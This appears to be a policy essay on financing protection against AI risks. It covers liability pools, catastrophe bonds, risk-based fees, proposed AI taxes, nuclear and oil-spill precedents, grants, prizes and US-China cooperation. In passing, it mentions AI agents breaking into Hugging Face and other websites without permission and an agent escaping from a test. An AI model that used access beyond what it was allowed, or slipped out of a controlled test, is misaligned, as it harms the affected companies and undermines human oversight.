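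Catastrophe bonds would bring in other investors, who put up money in advance, earn interest, and lose their money if a specified disaster happens. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* proposes bonds on which each developer pays a base rate plus a surcharge that depends on its safety practices. The money would be available when victims needed it. But the market for catastrophe bonds of all kinds is worth only tens of billions of dollars, and the surcharge would reflect a developer's safety practices only as accurately as the safety index measures them.

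*Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms* (Friedman, 2025) instead proposes making the other leading developers pay whatever the responsible one cannot. A formula based on computing power, number of model parameters and AI revenue would set their shares. If there were five developers worth $800 billion each, victims could in theory recover $4 trillion of a $5 trillion loss.

The company that causes the accident would still lose at most $800 billion, so the scheme would not directly make it more careful. But with a 0.1% annual risk at each company, every developer would face an expected loss of $3.2 billion a year from its four rivals' accidents, four times its expected loss from its own. Each would therefore have a strong reason to watch its rivals and share safety tools with them. It is doubtful that developers could see enough of each other's work to do so. Friedman would consider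 an exemption from antitrust law so that they could agree on safety practices. Forced sales of five companies' assets during a catastrophe would also bring in far less than $4 trillion.

### A state indemnity with risk-based fees

Trout wants the government to act as insurer. Developers would have to join the scheme if they train a model above a certain level of effective compute (computing power adjusted for the efficiency of the algorithms). They would pay a risk-based fee for each training run, and the government would cover the damage from a disaster.

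A government agency would estimate how bad various disasters would be, and a regular survey of experts would supply the probabilities. Most of the experts would be independent, but the developers would take part too because they know things that nobody else does. To encourage honest answers, Trout would pay the experts according to a method called the Bayesian Truth Serum. Each expert picks an answer and predicts how many others will pick each one. The score for an answer is

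score = ln(actual share who chose it / share that people predicted)

If 30% of the experts choose "1 in 1,000" when the average prediction was 15%, everyone who chose it scores ln 2, or about 0.69. The method relies on people's tendency to think their own opinion is more widespread than others think it is. Each expert therefore expects others to underestimate how popular the expert's true opinion is, so that opinion is the best answer to give.

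Developers have another reason to lie, because lower risk estimates mean lower fees. Trout would therefore ignore a developer's answers when calculating that developer's fee. But this tempts developers to exaggerate the risks to raise their rivals' fees. Trout sees that as a useful obstacle to collusion, but it would also bias the estimates upwards unless the independent experts greatly outnumbered the developers.

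The main advantage is that the fee can reflect the whole expected harm, including harm the company could never pay for afterwards. Suppose a $1 billion testing programme would halve the 0.1% risk. Under ordinary liability, the programme would save the $800 billion company only $0.4 billion a year, so the company wouldn't run it. Under Trout's scheme, it would save $2.5 billion in fees. The fee would work even for extinction, after which nobody could be compensated, because the developer pays before training begins.

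Trout would spend some of the money on shared safety research that developers choose through quadratic funding. The research would help them lower their risks and hence their fees. Trout acknowledges that both quadratic funding and the truth serum need more testing. The truth serum rewards people for reporting what they believe, so it can't help with a disaster that none of the experts has thought of, which is the problem Carpenter and colleagues describe.

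### What a levy should fall on

A tax on something easy to count would be simpler. Lawmakers and companies proposed several in 2026, mostly in response to the prospect of job losses:

- Representative Greg Casar's H.R. 10044, now before the U.S. Congress, would tax tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models read and write. The money would go to housing, infrastructure, child care and elder care, according to ModernAction (2026).
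- Senator Ron Wyden proposed a tax on the gross receipts of data-centre operators, and wants to give priority to people whom AI's economic effects harm, as Thomson Reuters' *Experts Unpack Proliferating AI Tax Proposals* reports.
- Senator Brian Schatz was preparing a tax on AI companies' revenue with rates that rise with size (Inshorts' *US Senator Schatz proposes a tax on AI companies' revenue* (2026)).
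- Senator Elizabeth Warren called for a tax based on data centres' energy use, which is the closest of these to a charge on computing power. Miller (2026), in *Senator Warren's AI Tax Proposal*, lists health care, education and support for people who lose their jobs among its purposes.
- Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill to make companies with more than $200 million in AI receipts hand half of their equity to the government once, according to The Trusted Professional's *Sanders Proposes AI Equity Tax to Fund Payments for Americans*.

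OpenAI published its own proposals in April in a 13-page paper, "Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age". The paper suggests higher taxes on large capital gains, corporate income or "sustained AI-driven returns", and possibly taxes on automated labour (quoted in Angelo, 2026, *Sam Altman’s big pitch to fix the big AI mess*). It also proposes a public fund that would give every citizen a stake in AI's growth. Sam Altman called the paper a starting point, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI calls for robot taxes, a public wealth fund* (2026).

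A general rise in corporate tax would make shops and car makers pay for AI's risks along with AI developers. Tech Policy Press' *OpenAI’s New Industrial Policy for the Intelligence Age Is a Policymercial* objects that OpenAI, in its policy paper, asks governments to pay for building the company further into the economy. Anthropic and OpenAI did not answer when Fortune (2026) asked whether they supported the AI taxes before Congress. Gabriel Weinberg, founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, said his company would be willing to pay a 10% tax on its token use.

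The possible levies differ in what they discourage and in how well they follow the danger.

| Charge on | What it discourages | How to avoid it | Does it track risk? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Computing power for training | Large training runs | Train abroad, or get more from each chip | Partly: larger models tend to be more capable, but safeguards earn no discount |
| Data centres' energy use | Building and running data centres | Build abroad, or use more efficient chips | Weakly: harmless work uses energy too |
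| Tokens | Using models, including for defence | Run an open-weight model privately | Weakly: one dangerous answer may be shorter than a harmless essay |
| Revenue | Selling AI services | Move sales abroad, or bundle AI with other products | Weakly: a dangerous model given away earns nothing |
| Assessed risk | Dangerous models and careless practices | Mislead the assessors | Closely, if the assessments are good |

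Suppose two developers each earn $10 billion a year. One tests carefully and has a 0.01% chance of causing the $5 trillion disaster, while the other is careless and has a 0.1% chance. Both would pay $500 million under a 5% revenue levy. Under a risk-based fee, the careful developer would still pay $500 million, but the careless one would pay $5 billion.

A charge on computing power is a reasonable compromise while no one can assess risk well. Developers would pay it before a dangerous model exists, and a threshold can exempt universities and small companies. Discounts for measures that outsiders can verify, such as secure test environments, would improve it.

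### Oil spills and nuclear accidents

The American system for oil spills shows how industry-funded protection works over decades. After the tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground in Alaska in 1989, Congress passed the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. The polluter has to pay first, usually up to a limit. The Oil Spill Liability Trust Fund covers other costs, mostly with a tax on oil that began at 5 cents a barrel and rose to 9 cents in 2017. The fund can pay for a clean-up immediately and bill the polluter later. It also pays when nobody can tell where a spill came from, which would be useful in a fund for victims of unidentified AI agents.

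The tax itself doesn't make tankers safer, because the rate is the same for a sound ship as for an unsafe one. At 9 cents a barrel, the tax on a cargo of two million barrels is $180,000 either way. Oil spills from tankers have still fallen greatly, probably because of other measures, such as the 1990 law's double-hull requirement and stricter liability.

The fund is also small compared with the cost of the worst accidents. When BP's Deepwater Horizon well blew out in 2010, the fund could spend at most $1 billion on any one incident, but the disaster cost BP more than $65 billion. BP could afford this, and agreed to waive a $75 million legal cap on its liability for economic damage. A smaller company might have gone bankrupt and left most of the cost to others.

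The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 did more to protect the nuclear industry from such a bill. Private insurers covered the first $60 million of damage from a reactor accident, the government promised another $500 million, and nobody was liable for the rest. In return for the government's promise, operators paid a yearly fee. Trout points out that this fee depended only on the plant's maximum power, so safer operation didn't lower it. At the original rate of $30 per megawatt of heat, a 3,000-megawatt reactor paid $90,000 a year.

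Since the 1970s, Congress has replaced the government's promise for large reactors with a pool much like the one Friedman proposes. Each site now carries $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the operators must pay up to about $166 million for every reactor they own, in yearly instalments. That brings the total available to about $16 billion.

The pool has never had to pay. Insurers spent about $71 million on claims and legal costs after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, well within the first layer. The Japanese government puts the cost of the Fukushima accident at more than ¥23 trillion, or roughly $150 billion, over nine times what the American system could provide. The American system can handle modest accidents, but there is little evidence of how it would handle a large one.

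American nuclear operators began monitoring one another after Three Mile Island, when they founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to inspect its members' plants. The pool was only part of the reason, because they feared public hostility and stricter rules as well as sharing the cost of another accident. Monitoring is also easier among electricity companies that serve different regions than among AI developers competing to build the same product.

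### Changing behaviour or raising money

A charge that reduces harm also raises less money. In the agent-test example, the flat charge raised $27,000, and the better charge, which led the developer to monitor, raised $8,000. A protective fund that relied on this money would lose 70% of its income if the policy worked.

Some of the fund's costs would fall as the risk fell, but many would not. Old flaws in shared software would still need repairs, and a pathogen network costs the same to run however carefully American developers behave. A foreign developer could release an open-weight model that creates new dangers without paying into the fund. The fund therefore needs steady revenue, which favours a charge on something companies will keep doing. A levy of 0.1% on the $725 billion that four technology companies planned to invest in 2026 would raise $725 million, but would be too low to change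 many investment plans.

Wanting revenue from AI companies can also make a government less willing to restrict them. Under Sanders's bill, the government would own half of each large AI company, so delaying a dangerous model would reduce the value of its own shares, much as it would for the OpenAI Foundation. A treasury that relied on a token tax would lose money whenever a regulator restricted a popular service.

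A separate charge for each aim is better: a risk-based fee to change behaviour, with no budget depending on it, and a small, broad levy to pay for protection. The two aims support each other in one respect. Unlike most taxes, a well-set corrective charge discourages harm rather than useful activity, so it raises public money with little damage to the economy, though the amount varies.

### Innovation, relocation, open models and the use of the money

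In Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive*, one expert, Bray, argues that an AI excise tax would hurt innovation and competitiveness and that consumers would end up paying it. Another, Lockwood, is open to a token tax. A corrective charge is partly meant to raise prices, because buyers should also face the cost of a dangerous product. A charge equal to the harm stops only activities whose benefits are smaller than their costs, including that harm.

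Bray's criticism applies more strongly to taxes on tokens or revenue, which fall as heavily on a hospital's use of AI as on a reckless experiment. AI also brings benefits that its developers can't charge for, and a government that counted only the external harms would slow AI down too much. It could prevent this by subsidising beneficial uses directly, so that developers would still have a reason to avoid harmful ones.

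A charge on training in the United States might also lead developers to train elsewhere, and the countries that gain from this have little reason to impose their own. Governments can respond by making payment a condition of selling in their market, much as ports turn away uninsured tankers. A developer that wants American customers would then have to pay no matter where it trained its model. But a foreign developer that doesn't sell in America would avoid the charge, and could still release a model that attackers use there.

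Open-weight models are the hardest case because their developers may earn little from them, can't see how people use them and can't withdraw them. Axios asks who should pay if a business builds an agent on an open model and the agent harms another company. Trout proposes charging developers at the training stage, which would at least reach them before release. The fee would have to be higher for models they intend to release openly, since anyone can remove the safeguards.

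The fee for releasing an open model should also count only the harm that the release adds. If an equally capable open model is already available, a second one makes little difference to attackers, so its fee should be close to zero. The first developer to release a dangerous capability should pay the most. Open models also have external benefits, as Hugging Face found when it used one to investigate the July break-in. Even a well-designed fee would leave a gap, because an American fee could not be collected from a Chinese developer that gives its models away, and it might lead some users to switch to those models.

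Finally, governments may spend the money on something other than protection. The sponsors of the 2026 bills mostly want to help workers and families, and none of the purposes listed above is repairing software or detecting pathogens. Spending the money this way would defeat the purpose of a levy meant to finance protection, but it would not weaken a corrective charge, which changes developers' behavior through what they pay.

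A trust fund with legally defined uses, like the one for oil spills, gives some protection against the money being spent on other things, but it doesn't guarantee an income. Congress let the oil tax that financed that fund lapse at the end of 1994 and did not bring it back until 2006. A levy for AI protection should therefore either have no expiry date or build up enough reserves to keep the fund running through a lapse.

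## Government budgets and cost sharing between countries

Taxes can stop free riding within a country, but officials still have to decide which protections to buy, and they may stop funding them once voters lose interest.

*Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) found that American voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. The paper estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness prevented about $15 in later damage. That figure is for natural disasters and may not carry over to AI, but the political incentive probably does, because politicians gain little electoral credit for preventing a cyberattack.

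Maintenance funding is the most vulnerable to budget cuts. In 2006, when officials feared a bird flu pandemic, California spent more than $200 million on mobile hospitals, ventilators and 50 million N95 respirators. In 2011, the state cut the money for maintaining them, which saved about $5.8 million a year, or 3% of what they had cost. By the time Covid-19 arrived, the mobile hospitals were no longer ready and the remaining respirators had expired. In 2025, the catalogue of software flaws nearly lost the single contract that funds it, even though its users still depended on it.

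An endowment would protect a programme from such cuts. At a return of 4% after inflation, $2 billion would pay for the proposed $80 million-a-year pathogen-sequencing programme indefinitely. But it would keep funding sequencing even if a better method came along. A safer arrangement is to guarantee funding for staff and maintenance for several years at a time and review the rest of the budget more often.

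### Grants

Britain's AISI uses grants for research whose results nobody can specify in advance. Its Systemic Safety Grants, launched in October 2024, offered up to £200,000 each for work on making society more resilient to deepfakes, cyberattacks and failures of AI in services such as health care and energy. The first round had £4 million of a planned £8.5 million, for about 20 projects. A £200,000 grant pays a small team for a year or two. The team might work out how a hospital can detect a failing AI system, but the hospital would still have to find the money to act on the advice.

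AISI's Alignment Project is larger. It began in July 2025 with £15 million and offered grants of £50,000 to £1 million, plus computing time. By February 2026, it had more than £27 million, about a fifth of it from OpenAI, and had made its first awards, to 60 projects in eight countries. OpenAI's contribution means British taxpayers are getting more research than they pay for. Most of the research is on prevention, and people in every country can use the published results.

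A grant pays for work whether or not it succeeds, so the funder bears the cost of failure. This lets small laboratories take on research that they could not risk their own money on. The drawback is that the funder has to choose between teams based on written proposals.

### Prizes

A prize funder doesn't have to guess which team will succeed, but it has to define success in advance. DARPA, the US military's research agency, did this in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ran from 2023 to 2025 and had teams build systems that find and patch software flaws without human help. DARPA planted flaws in real software, so it knew which flaws the systems should find. In the final, the seven systems together found 77% of the planted flaws and patched 61%. They also found 18 flaws that DARPA had not planted. Team Atlanta won $4 million, and Trail of Bits won $3 million for second place.

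Most of the contest's $29.5 million didn't depend on winning the final. Seven small companies shared $7 million to help them compete. A year before the final, each of the seven finalists received $2 million. The remaining $8.5 million was for the winners. Without the early payments, fewer small teams would probably have entered.

Prizes are not necessarily cheaper than grants either. Suppose five teams each need $1 million to attempt a problem, and each has an independent 20% chance of solving it. The chance that at least one succeeds is 67%, so the prize has to be about $7.4 million for the teams to break even on average. The funder's expected payout is then $5 million, the same as the cost of grants to all five teams. But the prize is more likely to attract teams that privately think their chances are good.

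A prize also pays only for what its rules describe. DARPA required the finalists to release their systems as open-source software, which made them public goods, and set aside another $1.4 million to help bring them into use. That money doesn't pay maintainers to review patches for years afterwards. Nobody has a test that could determine the winner of a prize for a goal such as making an AI system reliably do what people intend.

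### Advance market commitments

An advance market commitment is a binding promise to buy a product at a set price if someone develops it. It pays for each unit that buyers take, whereas a prize rewards an invention whether or not anyone uses it.

The best-known one concerned vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Rich countries already had a vaccine, but it missed some strains that were common in poor countries, and companies had little reason to build factories for customers who couldn't pay much. Italy, Britain, Canada, Russia, Norway and the Gates Foundation put up $1.5 billion, and the scheme opened in 2009. It worked as follows:

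1. Experts set a standard. Among other things, a vaccine had to cover the strains behind at least 60% of serious infections in the region where it would be used.
2. A company whose vaccine met the standard signed a contract to supply a fixed number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each.
3. In return, the company got a share of the $1.5 billion. The target was 200 million doses a year, so a company that promised 20 million got a tenth of the money, or $150 million.
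4. The company received its share as an extra $3.50 on each dose until the money ran out. In this example, it would earn $7 a dose on the first 43 million doses and at most $3.50 on the other 157 million.
5. Gavi, an international vaccine fund, and the countries using the vaccine paid the basic price. A country had to request the vaccine first, so donors didn't pay for doses that nobody wanted.

Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020) report in *Advance Market Commitments* that companies developed three vaccines, which reached more than 150 million children and saved an estimated 700,000 lives. Donors spent about $2,100 per life saved, not counting the vaccines' basic price. Nobody knows how many of those children would have been vaccinated without the commitment. Kremer and colleagues compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment and was adopted more slowly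 in poor countries. The comparison suggests that the commitment sped up adoption, though Kremer had helped develop the idea he was assessing.

Critics such as the sociologist Donald Light objected that Pfizer and GSK already had suitable vaccines in late development, so the money rewarded products that were coming anyway. Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, complained that these two companies received most of the subsidy. A cheaper vaccine from the Serum Institute of India became available only around the end of 2019. These are strong objections to calling the scheme a success at promoting invention, but weaker ones against its other aim of getting companies to build enough factories to supply poor countries.

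Fist and colleagues want the US government to make this kind of promise for drugs that work against many viruses. If q is the chance that development succeeds, N the number of treatments the government will buy, p the price, c the cost of making each one and K the cost of development, a company will try if

q × N × (p − c) ≥ K

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company spends $300 million developing a drug that has a 10% chance of working. Each treatment costs $20 to make, and the government promises to buy 50 million of them if the drug works. The price must be at least $80 for the company to break even on average. At that price, the government would pay $4 billion if the drug worked and nothing if it didn't.

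The promise has to be legally binding, because otherwise, once the company had developed the drug, the government could save almost $3 billion by offering just over $20 a treatment. The government must also promise to buy the drug for a stockpile, because there may be no pandemic before it expires. Even then, small companies may be unable to bear the risk. In 2004, the US government agreed to pay a company called VaxGen $877.5 million for 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine, mostly on delivery. VaxGen ran into technical problems and missed a deadline, and the government cancelled the contract in 2006.

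Advance market commitments would suit reusable respirators and metagenomic tests below a set price. They would be harder to use for AI chips that can prove what they have been running. A government could promise to buy 100,000 chips that meet a specification, but attackers can read the specification too, and a chip that met it in 2027 might be easy to fool by 2029.

| | When the government pays | Who bears the cost of failure | What the government must know in advance | Suitable for |
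| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grant | Before the work | The government | Which teams are promising | Research on controlling AI systems |
| Prize | After a success | The teams | How to recognise success | Tools that find flaws, attempts to defeat chip verification |
| Advance market commitment | When buyers take delivery | The company | Which product it needs, how much of it and at what price | Broad-spectrum antivirals, respirators |

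None of these rows covers maintainers, laboratory technicians or night-shift staff at an incident-response centre. Their salaries require an ordinary annual budget or a long contract.

### Resilience as a competitive advantage

Governments may find this spending easier to justify if it helps them compete. Jackson (2026) argues that it does in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, written for RAND, an American research organisation. He expects AI accidents to become normal, as they are in other complex systems. The country that gains most would then be the one with the largest benefit from AI after subtracting the harm from accidents, misuse and disruption. Developing the most advanced AI first would give a country only a head start. Jackson finds that American and Chinese strategy documents both discuss managing AI risks, but hardly treat it as a source of national advantage.

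Jackson illustrates the argument with a leader and a runner-up that gets the technology later but has 5% lower costs from AI incidents. The runner-up eventually overtakes the leader. His chart has no units, so to work out how long this would take, suppose AI brings each country a benefit of 100 a year and the runner-up starts two years late.

| Leader's yearly cost from AI incidents | Leader's net gain per year | Runner-up's net gain per year | When the runner-up's total overtakes the leader's |
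| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 | 80 | 81 | After 162 years |
| 50 | 50 | 52.5 | After 42 years |
| 90 | 10 | 14.5 | After about 6 years |
| 102 | −2 | 3.1 | Ahead from the start |

The result therefore depends on costs that are nearly as large as the benefits. Jackson says that resilience matters more as the risks get worse, and describes the incidents so far as relatively modest. On today's evidence, a small advantage in resilience wouldn't decide a race between countries. It could still be well worth paying for, because cutting a cost of 20 by 5% saves 1 a year for as long as AI is in use.

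Jackson's argument works best for protection that a country keeps for itself, such as backup systems for its own power grid. A government that values resilience because its rivals lack it has a reason not to share it. But accidents, which Jackson compares to fires, also spread across borders, so helping a rival prevent one that is likely to spread is a form of self-defence. He also expects a weakest-link problem among companies, and he does not want resilience to replace prevention.

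### What one country would pay for alone

No government can tax another, so a global public good depends on what each country is willing to pay. The simplest case is what Olson called a privileged group, in which one country gains enough from the good to pay for all of it. Protecting the ozone layer came close to this. In 1988, the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that cutting ozone-depleting chemicals would cost the United States $21 billion over the long run. It estimated that Americans would gain about $3.6 trillion if other countries joined in, mostly from fewer deaths from skin cancer, and about $1.4 trillion if the United States acted alone.

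The United States would probably benefit enough from several protections against AI risks to pay for them alone. American banks and hospitals run so much shared software that repairing it would be worth the cost even if no other country contributed. The same is true of methods for testing models, which the United States needs for its own developers, and of genetic sequencing at American airports, which would also warn other countries about a new virus.

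Other protections fail if only the leading country has them. American rules can't stop a supplier elsewhere from selling dangerous DNA, and monitoring at an airport detects an outbreak only after infected people have started to travel. Limits on dangerous AI research need checks on computing power wherever there are large numbers of chips. In these cases, a rich country may do best to pay for protections in other countries. Under the Nunn-Lugar programme, which began in 1991, the United States paid to secure and dismantle nuclear weapons in the former Soviet Union. It helped deactivate more than 7,600 warheads, many of which had once been aimed at American cities. But the programme needed the recipients' consent, and in 2012 Russia announced that it would not renew the agreement, partly because it no longer wanted Americans to have such access to its weapons sites.

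### Dividing the bill

When several countries have to pay, they can divide the cost by responsibility or by ability to pay. The principle of common but differentiated responsibilities, which climate negotiators adopted, draws on both. For AI, one rough measure of responsibility is a country's share of computing power. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about 75% of the computing power in known AI supercomputers and China about 15%. The United Nations divides its own budget by ability to pay, based mainly on national income. The United States is assigned 22%, the maximum for any country, and China about 20%.

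| Share of a $1 billion fund | By computing power | By the UN scale | Average of the two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | $750 million | $220 million | $485 million |
| China | $150 million | $200 million | $175 million |
| All other countries | $100 million | $580 million | $340 million |

Each country would obviously prefer one of these columns. Computing power is also an imperfect measure of responsibility. If an American company trains a model in a Gulf state for customers in Europe, all three places have some claim to the benefits and some responsibility for any harm.

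Fox (2025), in *When AI Policy is Handcuffed, Spend on Alignment*, suggests a simpler rule. Eleven countries that had set up or promised AI safety institutes would each pay 1% of their government's research budget into a Global Alignment Fund. He estimates that the world spent less than $400 million a year on alignment research, and that the fund would raise this almost tenfold. As a selective incentive, countries without advanced models might get access to other countries' models in return for joining, though Fox leaves the details open. By his figures, the United States accounts for roughly half of the eleven countries' combined GDP of about $60 trillion, so the fund would be far smaller without it.

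Two existing funds show how much the rules matter. The Multilateral Fund helps developing countries comply with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, and the Pandemic Fund, hosted by the World Bank, helps poorer countries prepare for outbreaks.

| | Multilateral Fund | Pandemic Fund |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Started | 1991 | 2022 |
| Who pays | Richer countries, in shares based on the UN scale | Governments and foundations, as much as each chooses |
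| Who decides | Seven richer and seven developing countries | Nine governments that give, nine that can receive, one foundation and two civil-society members |
| What it pays for | The agreed extra cost of replacing ozone-depleting chemicals | Disease monitoring, laboratories and trained staff |
| Money | $965 million for 2024 to 2026 | $885 million in grants from its first two rounds, in 2023 and 2024 |
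| Results | Countries have phased out nearly 99% of the chemicals | Projects in 75 countries, with little evidence yet of their effect on outbreaks |

Both funds give recipients as many votes as donors. In the Multilateral Fund, neither group can outvote the other, because a decision without consensus needs a majority of each. This probably made developing countries more willing to accept a treaty about a problem they had done little to cause.

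The big difference is that preparing for pandemics has no end point. A refrigerator factory that stops using a banned chemical faces a cost that engineers can calculate, and the job is done once it has switched. When the Pandemic Fund began, the World Bank and the World Health Organization put the gap in international funding for preparedness at $10.5 billion a year. The fund's first two rounds covered about 4% of that, averaged over two years.

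Other conditions also helped the Multilateral Fund. Companies had found affordable substitutes for the chemicals, the treaty restricted trade with countries that had not joined, and outsiders could check the results. In 2018, scientists reported that one banned chemical, CFC-11, was disappearing from the atmosphere more slowly than expected. Monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan helped trace much of the new pollution to eastern China, and emissions fell after the authorities there cracked down.

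Much of this model could work for DNA screening. Suppliers are fairly easy to list, the extra cost of screening can be calculated, and countries could refuse to buy from suppliers that don't screen. A fund that paid those costs for small suppliers in poorer countries would be cheap, and test orders could show whether those suppliers were screening. General preparedness for AI emergencies looks more like the work of the Pandemic Fund, and voluntary pledges would probably leave it just as short of money.

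### What has been agreed so far

Scientists have agreed on more than their governments have. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, whose contributors include researchers at American and Chinese AI companies, added societal resilience as a fourth main area of research, alongside assessing risks, building safe systems and controlling them after release. The contributors added it because growing misuse and malfunctions had convinced them that prevention was not enough. Their priorities include faster patching of critical infrastructure, worldwide screening of DNA orders and shared reporting of serious cyberattacks that involve AI. They argue that rivals can often share this kind of research while losing little or no competitive advantage.

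However, the Singapore Consensus is a research agenda and does not commit any government to spending. It also notes that existing methods could have prevented many recent incidents, so better incentives matter as well as more research.

At a summit in Washington in September 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to set up a communication channel between the United States and China for AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, according to Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* (2026). An investor points out in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks* that the channel's usefulness will depend on what counts as an incident and who answers at each end.

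Experts differ on which incidents would trigger the planned channel between the US and China. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the consultant Paul Triolo expects one trigger to be an AI agent getting into websites in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental attack that shuts down a hospital. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese company as they did into Hugging Face, that would meet Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's. Triolo adds that each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents.

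Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this. In Shenzhen, Trump also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

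Neither meeting is known to have produced any shared funding. Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Such an exchange may prove more useful than shared funding, because a good testing method is a best-shot good and costs almost nothing to pass on. It is unclear whether the exchange has taken place. The next opportunity is the G20 summit in Miami in December, where the two leaders are expected to meet, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*.

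### Secrecy, dual-use tools and distrust

An incident channel is useful only if the other side believes what it hears. Suppose that 80% of break-ins by another country's AI agents are accidents and 20% are deliberate attacks. If the government responsible says "it was an accident" in every case, the message tells the victim nothing, and the chance of an accident is still 80%. Now suppose the government has to send technical records too, and that an attacker could fake convincing ones only a quarter of the time. Convincing records would then raise the chance of an accident to 94%:

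0.8 / (0.8 + 0.2 × 0.25) = 0.94

But the most convincing records may also reveal how the agents work or what a developer was testing. Triolo expects the channel's survival in tense periods to depend on how well it protects this information. The two governments could agree in advance which records to send, so that nobody has to decide during a crisis what is too secret to share.

Tools that serve both defence and attack are harder to share. If the United States gave China a system that finds flaws in power-grid software, China could repair its own grid and look for weaknesses in the American one. Finished fixes are safer to share if both sides can install them quickly. Tests for dangerous biological knowledge raise a similar problem, because people might learn from the questions themselves. Governments could exchange the method and the pass mark while each writes its own questions.

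Blomquist and colleagues suggest that countries with advanced AI that are outside the main rivalries could lead on safety, though they note that the most capable countries are currently competitors. Singapore does this in a modest way by bringing researchers together. A neutral country could also host the shared hardware for testing ways to verify computing power, so that neither the United States nor China had to trust equipment the other controlled.

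Competition also limits what the two governments will discuss. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows. Chan thinks an AI arms-control treaty is very unlikely in the foreseeable future.

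A country can protect itself without waiting for one. Jackson points out that most resilience measures work even if nobody knows who caused an incident. A hospital's backup generator runs whether the power cut came from a hostile government, a criminal or an AI agent that escaped from a test.
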